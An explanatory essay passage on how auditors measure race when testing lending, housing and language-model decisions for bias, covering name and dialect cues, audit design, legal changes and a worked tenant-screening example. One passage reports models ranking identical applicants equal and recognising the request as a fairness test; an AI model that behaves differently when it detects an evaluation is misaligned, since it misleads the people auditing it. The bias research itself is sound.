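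Photographs are a suitable benchmark for a loan officer who meets applicants or looks them up online, but they are less relevant to software that receives only a form. If the form includes a name and address, a lender could still infer race from those. BISG may measure that inference poorly, because it estimates how many people with a given name call themselves Black. This can differ from how many readers would take the name to be Black, as it did for Jerome in the résumé experiment.

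Changing the benchmark may change which tool looks best. Pipal and colleagues also tested the tools on 300 authors cited in political science journals, whose race a research assistant had judged from public profiles. Pyethnicity, the most accurate single tool on the voters overall, matched the assistant's judgment for 71% of the authors it could be scored on, while Haiku matched it for 89% of those it labelled. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the benchmark, because the authors came from many countries and the sample included extra hard cases. The benchmark was also imperfect, since the assistant could not determine the race of 63 authors and a second person who checked some of the others agreed about 87% of the time.

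An auditor therefore needs to decide which dimension of race the decision-maker responds to, and then test the proxy on people whose race is known on that dimension. Voter files are convenient for this, but a company's customers may differ from the voters of North Carolina. *Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) instead studied racial inference using the self-reported race of Uber users who had agreed to share it for research. A company that recruits such a sample could also ask participants what race strangers take them to be, to find out whether its proxy predicts reflected race as well as self-classification.

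## Race signalled to language models

A chatbot often has access to a user's name, earlier conversations and writing style, and may infer the user's race from them. To test whether this affects the answers, researchers send a model the same request many times and vary only the racial cue, a feature of the text meant to signal a person's race.

A user might ask, for example, what starting salary to request for a software job in Seattle. One version of the prompt gives the user's name as Tyrone, and another gives a name more common among white people. If Tyrone gets a lower figure, researchers conclude that the model is biased against Black users. This is a résumé audit with a model in place of the employer. Philosophers' questions about what changing a name has to do with race apply here too.

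Researchers can also state the user's race, rewrite the request in African American English, or put one of the person's earlier conversations before it. Most studies use one of these cues and describe the result as the model's treatment of a racial group. This assumes that the cues are interchangeable, so that a study using dialect would reach the same conclusion as a study using names. That assumption is a testable claim of convergent validity.

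### Dialect and stated race

Research on dialect provided early evidence against the assumption. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues asked models to complete sentences such as "A person who says ... tends to be", filling the gap with a remark in either African American English or Standard American English. Other prompts named the person's race instead. The models described Black people more favourably when the prompt named their race than when only the dialect signalled it.

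Newer models still show this split. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models in early 2026. One experiment put different names into 211 short biographies, and all 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 percentage points on average. The other presented the same self-introductions in African American English and Standard American English, and all 19 models rated the speakers of African American English as less hireable, by 30.5 points.

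Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected when they trained their models to avoid the well-known bias against Black names in hiring, and that they did not address bias against dialect. The experiments did not test this explanation, but it fits another finding, that 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, a trait that hiring audits seldom cover.

The two experiments used different texts, so the sizes of the gaps are not strictly comparable. Dialect is also part of the writing that the model is judging. A model that calls a message in African American English unprofessional may be applying a convention about workplace writing without inferring the writer's race. That judgment would still harm people who write that way, but it would not show how the model treats Black people who write in Standard American English.

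### Four cues compared

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested the assumption directly with 14.8 million prompts. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in a version from December 2025, and two small models that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The imaginary users asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request, or whether something that had happened to them was illegal. The researchers chose questions for which the right answer does not depend on the user's race. They compared four kinds of cue:

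- **Names:** a line resembling a chatbot's memory gave the user's first name, from one of three lists of 200.
- **Stated race:** the same kind of line described the user as, for example, "a Black male".
- **Dialect:** another model translated the request into African American English. A native speaker checked all 546 translated phrases and corrected two.
- **Earlier conversations:** the request followed a real exchange between a chatbot and a Black or white American, from one of two datasets.

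For each question, the researchers subtracted the model's answer without a cue from its answer with one. If two cues signal the same thing, the answers to the same questions should change most under both. The table gives the average correlations between these changes.

| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Different lists of names, same race | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from different datasets, same race | 0.92 |
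| Names and stated race, same race | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues, same race | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues, Black users | 0.49 |
| All pairs of different cues, same race | 0.66 |
| Black and white users, same cue | 0.98 |

The results in the last two rows fail one of Campbell and Fiske's requirements, because changing the kind of cue affected the answers more than changing the race signalled.

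Black and white users can get different answers even when the correlation is 0.98. Suppose the cue for a white user changes three salary recommendations by +$2,000, −$1,000 and +$500, while the cue for a Black user changes them by +$1,000, −$2,000 and −$500. The correlation is 1, but the Black user gets $1,000 less every time. Researchers therefore also have to compare average answers. In this study, the averages for Black and white users were close when the cue was a name or an earlier conversation, but often differed when it was dialect or stated race.

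*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) found closer agreement between cues in 10.5 million responses from seven models. The study did not test dialect, and it correlated the models' answers rather than the changes each cue produced. Some questions get a "yes" whatever the cue, which raises the correlation. Even so, the choice of cue could change the study's conclusions about bias, and more explicit cues generally produced larger differences between groups.

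Tonneau and colleagues allowed the models to answer only with yes, no or a number. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compared dialect with stated identity in more than 24,000 open-ended answers from two models, and its results also depended on the cue.

### Where the direction of bias changes

Tonneau and colleagues measured bias by dividing the average answer for Black users by the average for white users. A ratio above 1 means Black users got more "yes" answers or higher salary recommendations. The table gives the lowest and highest ratios that different cues produced.

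| Model | Health | Legal | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.993 to 1.077 | 0.959 to 1.024 | 0.999 to 1.018 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 to 1.025 | 0.950 to 1.000 | 0.994 to 1.015 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.001 to 1.075 | 0.984 to 1.063 | 0.920 to 1.006 |

The researchers report that the direction of bias reverses in eight of these nine cases, all except OLMo's health advice. They count a reversal when two cues give ratios on opposite sides of 1 and the confidence intervals do not overlap. One of the two ratios can therefore be too close to 1 to matter in practice, as in Llama's legal advice, where the highest ratio rounds to 1.000.

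A stricter count would require one cue to favour Black users by at least 1% and another to favour white users by at least 1%. Only Llama's health advice, GPT-5.2's legal advice and OLMo's legal advice qualify. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, an auditor could report that Black users got 4% fewer "yes" answers or 2% more, depending on the cue. In the other cases, the choice of cue mostly determines how large the gap is, or whether the auditor finds one.

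A single cue led to a different verdict from the majority of cues 32% of the time. The possible verdicts were bias towards Black users, bias towards white users and no bias. Dialect led to a different verdict from the majority in six of the nine cases, but this does not show that dialect gives the wrong answer, because the majority verdict tends to be the verdict from names. The three lists of names give almost the same results but count as three separate cues.

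### Why the cues give different results

One reason is that the models often failed to infer the user's race from the cue. Tonneau and colleagues gave them the same prompts and asked whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race. The table gives the share of prompts with a Black cue for which the model answered "Black".

| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
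| Names, depending on the list | 8.6% to 35.6% | 4.7% to 11.2% | 0% |
| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Earlier conversations, depending on the dataset | 0.2% | 0.1% to 1.7% | 0% |

Where the models' guesses about users' race were related to their advice, the guesses predicted the advice better than the race the researchers had meant to signal. Llama advised users to seek medical care 5 percentage points more often when it guessed they were Black than when it guessed they were white. After controlling for that guess, the intended race made a difference of only 0.4 points.

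Cues also change the text in ways unrelated to race. A typical request had 42 words, but adding an earlier conversation raised the total to 182 or 288, depending on the dataset. The prompt's reading level, calculated from word and sentence length, helped predict the answer for every model and type of advice.

OLMo never predicted from dialect that a user was Black, yet it recommended salaries 8% lower for requests in African American English than for those in Standard American English. It may have been responding to the wording itself. This comparison does not show whether the model was responding to a Black dialect specifically or to any non-standard dialect. Adding a non-standard dialect associated with white speakers would help distinguish the two, but would also introduce differences of region and class.

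When a model has access to a user's earlier conversations, their topic seems to affect its advice most. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, found that topic predicted a model's advice much better than the user's demographic group did. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342, whereas individual conversations could change the recommendation by up to $20,000. If Black and white users tend to discuss different topics, they could receive different advice even if the model never infers anyone's race.

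### When both groups get the same answer

Near-identical answers for users with Black and white names could mean that the model treats the two groups alike, or that it seldom infers race from the names. Suppose that a model answers yes 10 percentage points less often to users it infers are Black. It infers this for 8.6% of users with Black names, which is GPT-5.2's rate for one of the lists, and for none of the users with white names. The formula from the police-search example gives a measured gap of $0.086 \times 10 = 0.86$ points, which is so small that an auditor could easily conclude that the model is unbiased.

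To rule this out, the auditor can check whether the model picks up the cue in the same kind of request that the audit uses. Asking about a name on its own is not enough. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, showed four models 30 names with no other text, and the models identified the intended race every time. The models that Tonneau and colleagues tested seldom did so when a name came with a request for advice.

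A model may also use information that does not appear in its answers to direct questions. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested for this by training simple classifiers on two models' internal calculations. The classifiers identified users' demographic groups somewhat better than always guessing the largest group, but not well. This supports the view that earlier conversations are a weak cue.

Stating the user's race makes the model unlikely to miss the cue, but it may also make the test obvious. If a model treats Black and white users equally when their race is stated but penalises African American English, as in the work on dialect prejudice, the equal treatment does not show that the model is unbiased in general.

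An audit can also miss a gap because it has too little data. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked for this by adding artificial gaps to their results. In rankings of four people, their method estimated an artificial gap of 0.50 places as 0.48. It estimated a gap of 0.10 places as 0.08, but with too much uncertainty to rule out zero. The audit would therefore probably have found a large gap in the models' answers. The researchers did not measure whether the models had detected the names.

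Equal answers are good evidence of equal treatment only if the model inferred race from the cue, the audit could have detected a gap that matters, and the model was not responding to an obvious test. An auditor who wants to know only how the model treats users called Tyrone does not need the first condition. If the model seldom infers race from that name, its advice to these users may be no worse than its advice to others, although it might treat them differently if their race were made clear.

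### What else a name signals

When answers do differ, the cause may be something other than race. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate the names in their test. The volunteers associated Black names with lower social status in 56% of ratings, but never did so for white names. They took Hispanic names to belong to foreign-born people in 95% of ratings. Morla and colleagues therefore interpret any gap as a response to everything the name signals, not to race alone.

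*AgentFairBench* compares the hiring, lending and medical triage decisions that models make about fictional profiles that differ only in name. Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from four models and ran 34 tests for differences between six groups, defined by race and gender. Four tests, all in hiring, were significant after correction for the number of tests. White men's names got the lowest average score in each, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Lower perceived class is an unlikely explanation, since none of the volunteers who rated the names associated white names with low status.

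An earlier draft of the study had reported a much larger disparity because of a statistical mistake. The researchers had divided the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups by the typical difference between two runs of the same prompt. Even if every group's score is random, the range of six scores tends to be larger than the difference between two. If $R_k$ is the range of $k$ scores from the same normal distribution, then

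$$\frac{E[R_6]}{E[R_2]} = \frac{2.53}{1.13} \approx 2.25.$$

The draft's ratio was about 2.4, so nearly all of the apparent disparity came from comparing six scores with two.

*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) avoids names because the same name can signal different groups in different places. Jean, for instance, is usually a woman's name in English and a man's name in French. The test instead describes traits or practices associated with a group, such as wrinkles to signal age. But a practice associated with a racial group can also suggest class or religion.

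### How models split names

Names also differ in how language models divide them, which human readers would not notice. The models process text in pieces called tokens, which can be whole words or fragments. A model may treat "Emily" as one token but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee".

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined the programs that divide text into tokens (tokenizers) in 12 families of models. Among 7,469 relatively common first names, 47.2% of those associated with white people were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black people. They still found Black names less likely to be single tokens after controlling for how common and how long each name was.

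Nayeem and Rafiei matched 200 single-token names with names split into several tokens, choosing pairs of the same race and gender and of similar length and frequency. Partway through each model's calculations, they measured the probabilities of certain adjectives, such as "excellent" for a fellowship applicant or "worried" for a patient. Averaged over three models, single-token names shifted the probabilities towards these adjectives by 2 to 3 percentage points. Two names that signal the same race can therefore have different effects inside a model.

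The evidence that this changes decisions is weaker. By the models' final output, the effect had reversed for hiring and for medical cases. Splitting names into several tokens may not be the cause either, since single-token names may have appeared more often in the models' training text. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, found no clear relation between the number of tokens in a name and how often small models completed a sentence with it, though they only compared averages on a graph.

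Long lists of names reduce the effect of any one name's quirks, which may be why Tonneau and colleagues got almost the same results from three lists with little overlap. But a long list does not help if the tokenizer splits the Black names into multiple tokens more often than the white ones. An auditor can check this by counting the tokens in each name before running the test.

### How the design of the audit affects the result

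The format of a question can also change a model's answer. Lukk reported in *FairFund-Bench* (2026) that models deciding who should get charitable aid favoured minority applicants when rating aid requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using profiles from *AgentFairBench* and sending 40,726 requests to five models.

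None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction. An extended test of hiring ruled out a ranking penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 places. The lending and triage results were less precise, so a small penalty could exist there.

List order had a clearer effect. In rankings of four people, being listed first improved a person's position by 0.11 places, about twice the largest racial effect in the rankings, although the difference was within the margin of error. The small models that Bhetwal and colleagues tested favoured the first of two names much more strongly, by odds of between 2.5 and 22 to 1. An auditor who always lists the white name first could mistake this preference for racial bias, so each group has to appear equally often in each position.

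The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study ranked all applicants equal every time when the applications differed only in name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the applications also differed in quality. The ties are therefore poor evidence of how a model would rank real applicants, who seldom submit identical applications.

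When Vohra and Ravikiran compared ratings of the same applications, rewording the instructions changed the gap between Black and white applicants by 0.01 points on a five-point scale, which was indistinguishable from zero. The change had first appeared to be 0.32 points, but the reworded test had paired Black and white names with different applications.

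## Whether to measure race, and how to choose a measure

Auditors can test a language model with invented users, but to audit decisions about real people they need to know those people's race. They can ask people their race, have someone judge it from a photograph, or infer it from a name and address. Andrus and Villeneuve, in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), argue that all of these methods carry risks for the people an audit should protect, and that collecting more data is not always the right solution.

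### What goes unnoticed without racial data

Companies that have no racial data learn about discrimination mostly from complaints. Andrus and Villeneuve describe a cycle in which a company releases a system, users expose something egregious, and the company hastily repairs it. Google, for example, removed the label "gorilla" from its photo software after the software applied it to pictures of Black people. That error was obvious, but someone who is turned down for a flat does not know whom else the landlord refused, so they cannot tell whether they are part of a pattern.

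The number of complaints also depends on whether anyone is there to take them. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), private fair housing groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 housing complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. Over the same period, federal attempts to cut the groups' funding forced some to close temporarily and most to reduce their services, so the fall is poor evidence that discrimination declined. The housing department (HUD) and the Justice Department also refused to give the Alliance their complaint data, for the first time since its annual reports began in 1996.

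During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal health officials asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but many state and local authorities did not provide it. According to Andrus and Villeneuve, this largely obscured the greater danger to Black, Indigenous and Latino Americans until the data improved.

### The risks of collecting it

A list of people's races can help someone discriminate against them. Governments increasingly request or buy data that companies hold, and this data can expose people who never shared any themselves. For example, Andrus and Villeneuve note that the US immigration agency bought mobile phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants.

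People may also stop sharing information once they learn where it goes. When users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had given their HIV status to analytics firms, far fewer of them disclosed their status. If the people most at risk of discrimination are the least willing to state their race, an audit will miss many of them.

Organisations also find new uses for data they already have. In 2019 the US government developed a tool called PATTERN to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020 officials told the Bureau of Prisons to use it to decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic, although its data had not been collected for that purpose.

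Other risks come from the categories. People may feel rejected when a form or an observer puts them in the wrong group, and a broad category can hide a smaller group that has its own problems. If an organisation keeps reporting differences by race without studying how it treats people, readers may conclude that the differences are natural. An audit can also distract from a more basic objection. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* notes that most of the debate about pre-trial risk scores concerns their bias, although jailing people on the basis of statistical correlations itself departs from legal norms.

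Technical safeguards deal with only some of these risks. One method changes some people's recorded race at random, so nobody can be sure of any individual's answer. This shrinks the measured gap between groups, as accidental labelling mistakes do. But the auditor knows the rate of switching and can correct for it, with some loss of precision. Encryption can let a company calculate group totals without seeing anyone's answer. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that neither approach gives people a say in which categories exist or what the company does with the results.

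### Inferred race, or no audit?

Jacobs and Wallach think inferring people's race is likely to do harm even when researchers do it carefully, because a better algorithm would still assign people to contested categories without asking them. Many people would find this intrusive. Facebook faced a public backlash when users learned that it had been inferring their "ethnic affinity".

The case for using proxies anyway is that the alternative is often no audit at all. Without inferred race, for instance, the government could hardly have brought its case against the car lender Ally. Proxies are often inaccurate, but an auditor can sometimes correct for their errors or put bounds on them, which is impossible without any racial data.

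The strength of the objection depends on what happens to the labels. An auditor who calculates probabilities, adds them up to estimate a gap and then deletes them has labelled people only briefly, and nobody acts on any individual's label. A company that keeps an inferred race in each customer's file creates the privacy risk and makes it easier to use the labels for other purposes. So there is a reasonable case for inferring race when the auditor cannot ask people and keeps only group totals. Inferring race is much harder to justify when the company could legally ask but finds it awkward.

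### What European law allows

The European Union treats racial or ethnic origin as a special category of personal data, which organisations may process only under strict conditions. Its AI Act originally made an exception for companies that develop high-risk systems and need such data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced this exception with a broader one, Article 4a, which also covers developers of other AI systems and organisations that use AI. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

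An organisation that relies on Article 4a has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
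- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Developers of high-risk systems must look for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that this and the other high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Article 4a permits everyone else to test for bias but does not require it.

Two of the conditions could make audits harder. The ban on access by other parties seems to stop a company from giving its records to an independent auditor. A company that deletes its racial data after correcting a bias will also have to collect more to check whether the correction lasted. Article 4a gives no guidance on how to measure racial or ethnic origin, so a company could meet all six conditions with a measure that does not suit its purpose.

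### Perceived race in American law

American civil rights laws forbid intentional discrimination, but courts have disagreed about whether they protect people whose race the discriminator got wrong. In *Estate of Amos v. City of Page* (2001), a federal appeals court allowed a claim that police had made less effort to find a missing white man because they mistook him for a Native American. In *Butler v. Potter* (2004), a trial court held that federal employment law protects members of a group, not people whom an employer wrongly believes to be members. California avoids the problem because its statute explicitly covers perceived race.

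If perceived race is enough for a claim, the most direct evidence is observed race as the landlord or employer judged it. Under the narrower rule, a claimant would also have to show that they belong to the group, and the court would need some other measure of race to decide whether they do.

### The retreat from disparate impact

Racial statistics matter most in disparate impact cases, where a neutral rule harms one group more than others without adequate justification. The diploma requirement in *Griggs* is the classic example. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to remove the disparate impact standard from their rules, guidance and enforcement, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes.

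By the end of 2026 most of the main agencies had complied. In credit, a rule that took effect on 21 July removed the "effects test", which dated from 1977 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The Justice Department had already dropped disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The health department did the same in July (LeadingAge, *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*), and so did the education department (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

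In June the Justice Department also declared the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment unconstitutional. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that this opinion does not change the statute or end private and state claims. Employers therefore have to choose between testing their hiring tools, which the government may regard as paying too much attention to race, and not testing, which exposes them to lawsuits.

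Housing is less settled. In January, HUD proposed removing its disparate-impact rules and leaving the question to the courts, and in August this was still a proposal. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, as NLIHC, a coalition that campaigns for affordable housing, points out. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, a decision that NFHA (2026) welcomed.

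In its August notice, HUD (2026) argues that an organisation can discover an unintended disparity only by studying its results by race, and that fear of liability then pushes it to treat racial groups differently to even out the numbers. HUD also argues that the usual racial categories are arbitrary, which makes it harder to justify using them.

The risk in the first argument is real, but an organisation can also respond to a disparity by dropping the rule that caused it. An employer can stop asking for an irrelevant diploma, for example, without considering any applicant's race. The second argument is right that the categories are arbitrary, but a landlord who turns away people he sees as Black causes the same harm however arbitrary his idea of blackness is. The arbitrariness is a reason to choose and test a measure carefully.

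### Choosing a measure for a tenant-screening model

Andrus and Villeneuve say auditors need to understand how unequal treatment is likely to arise before they can pick the right dimension of race. The procedure below starts from that advice and uses the example of an invented company whose software scores rental applicants on their credit, eviction and criminal records. Landlords see the score and then meet the applicants who pass.

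1. **Name the harm.** The company wants to know whether reliable tenants are being refused homes because of race. It studies 2,000 applicants who paid their rent on time for the past two years, so that nearly every refusal in the sample is a plausible mistake. This leaves out first-time renters, who need a separate check.
2. **Say who or what reacts to race, and through which dimension.** The software never sees the applicants, but their records may reflect their family's wealth and where they grew up. The landlord does see them, and so can react to observed race.
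3. **Choose the measure.** For the software, the company uses self-classification. This is a judgment call, because an eviction record may also reflect how an earlier landlord saw the tenant. For the landlords, it uses observed race.
4. **Check it with a second measure.** The 2,000 applicants are a subsample of 10,000 who answered a question about their race. They agree to provide a photograph, and three people who know nothing else about them record the race they see.
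5. **Report the results under both measures**, including for the decision that each measure suits less well.

Suppose that 500 of the 2,000 classify themselves as Black. Observers see 400 of these as Black, along with 50 of the other 1,500. The software rejects 30% of those who call themselves Black and 20% of the rest. Landlords then refuse 20% of the remaining applicants whom they see as Black and 10% of the others. If the observers see people as the landlords do, the company will find these rates:

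| Refused | Self-classified as Black | Everyone else | Gap | Seen as Black | Everyone else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the software | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0 points | 28.9% | 20.6% | 8.2 points |
| By landlords, among those the software passed | 18.0% | 10.3% | 7.7 points | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 points |
| At either stage | 42.6% | 28.3% | 14.3 points | 43.1% | 28.6% | 14.5 points |

The choice of measure affects the gap at each stage, but the company would miss this if it looked only at the last row, where the choice makes little difference. The software's gap is larger by self-classification and the landlords' gap is larger by observed race, which suggests that the two respond to different things and need different remedies. The company can change which records the software uses, but that would not stop landlords from refusing people on sight.

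A tenants' group could test the landlords without collecting any applicant's race by sending pairs of people with similar finances but different appearances to view the same flats. This test, the housing version of a résumé audit, would not show whether the software's use of old eviction records harms Black applicants.

### Small groups, cost and official statistics

The evidence that landlords respond to appearance comes from the few people whose perceived race differs from the race they report. Among those the software passed, landlords refused 8 of the 40 (20%) who were seen as Black but did not call themselves Black, and 7 of the 70 (10%) who called themselves Black but were not seen that way. The difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so it could easily be chance.

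Small racial groups have the same problem. If the sample includes 40 American Indian applicants and the software rejects 30% of them, the standard error is again about 7 points. Cutting it to 2 points would take about 525 American Indian applicants. The company could combine several years of data, or invite every applicant from a small group into the subsample. It should still publish the figure with its margin of error, because folding the group into "Other" would hide any problem. Interviews may reveal more than statistics when a group is very small, and Andrus and Villeneuve recommend such qualitative methods.

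Having observers judge people's race from photographs costs much more than asking people for their race. At three judgments per person, judging all 10,000 applicants takes 30,000 judgments, while judging 2,000 of them takes 6,000. Andrus and Villeneuve consider labelling by observers too expensive for large datasets but useful for small, high-quality ones when people are likely to discriminate by appearance.

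The larger problem may come from people who do not answer. Suppose the company asks about race after the decision, and 70% of accepted applicants reply but only 35% of rejected ones do. True rejection rates of 30% and 20% would appear as 17.6% and 11.1%, and the measured gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to 6.5. Asking before the decision avoids this, as long as neither the software nor the landlord can see the answer.

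To make its data comparable with official statistics, the company can use the federal wording for the self-classification question and add more detailed options under each category. It can then combine the detailed answers to match the federal standard each dataset uses. Observed race has no official counterpart, which is a good reason to collect it alongside self-classification rather than instead of it.

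### Fixing the measure in advance

A company with two measures of race can publish the results from whichever makes it look better. In the example, it could report a gap of 7.7 points for landlords and 8.2 for the software, although the better-suited measure gives 10 for each. If it could also choose among three ways of counting multiracial applicants, it would have six versions of every gap.

Chance adds to the temptation to report the smallest gap. Suppose that all six versions estimate a true gap of 10 points, each with an independent error of typically 3 points. The smallest estimate will average about 6.2 points. Analyses of the same applicants share much of their error, so the real reduction would be smaller, but it would still favour the company.

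Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering their plans before a trial. The company could file a plan with a regulator or another outside body before it sees any results by race. The plan would specify the main measure for each decision, the racial schema, the rule for multiracial applicants and the size of the gap that requires action. The company could still run other analyses, but it would have to label them as additions and explain any departure from the plan.

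A company can still register a measure that makes it look good, especially if it has seen earlier data. The outside body therefore has to ask why the measure suits the harm, and the company has to publish the results from the second measure whatever they show. A form such as Mickel's CIRCSheet could record the reasons.

### Who should decide

In *Measurement as Governance in and for Responsible AI* (2021), Abigail Jacobs argues that decisions about measurement are a hidden form of governance. Whoever designs a measure decides who belongs in which category and which systems count as fair, although these decisions look like technical details. If the tenant-screening company records only "Black" and "not Black", it has decided that its audit will not detect discrimination against Latino applicants. Jacobs proposes using content validity and consequential validity to make such choices explicit.

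Andrus and Villeneuve worry that private companies will make these choices in their own interest. A company that holds the data can pick a test and adjust its system until it passes, without improving anything for the people concerned. Insurers have already popularised a definition that suits them, "actuarial fairness", under which each person pays for their own risk. This definition can justify charging people more because of a characteristic they cannot change.

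Their main proposal is to give control of the data to the people it describes. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and govern it together. In a data trust, an independent trustee manages it on their behalf. Either could let applicants decide which racial categories the company uses, what it may test and when it must delete the data. Indigenous peoples have taken this approach furthest. Some tribes that collected their own data replaced the "blood quantum" standards that outsiders had used to define membership with their own definitions.

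Tribes already have governments that can make such decisions, whereas rental applicants seldom know one another. A cooperative of applicants might attract mainly people who need the money it pays for data, and its members might disagree about the categories. Its decisions would also affect people who never joined, since data about some applicants can reveal things about others. Andrus and Villeneuve acknowledge most of these problems and doubt that such bodies will form unless anti-discrimination and privacy laws push companies to work with them. The retreat from disparate impact has weakened that pressure in the United States. In Europe, the ban on sharing sensitive data could prevent a company from giving a trust its records.

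A more modest arrangement would divide the decisions. Tenants' groups are well placed to say which harms matter and whether the categories describe tenants accurately, without needing to hold anyone's data. Statisticians can work out how many people the audit needs and how far to trust the labels. An outside body can approve the plan and make sure the company publishes what it promised. The company would still pay for the audit and supply the records, but it would no longer choose the test others use to judge it.
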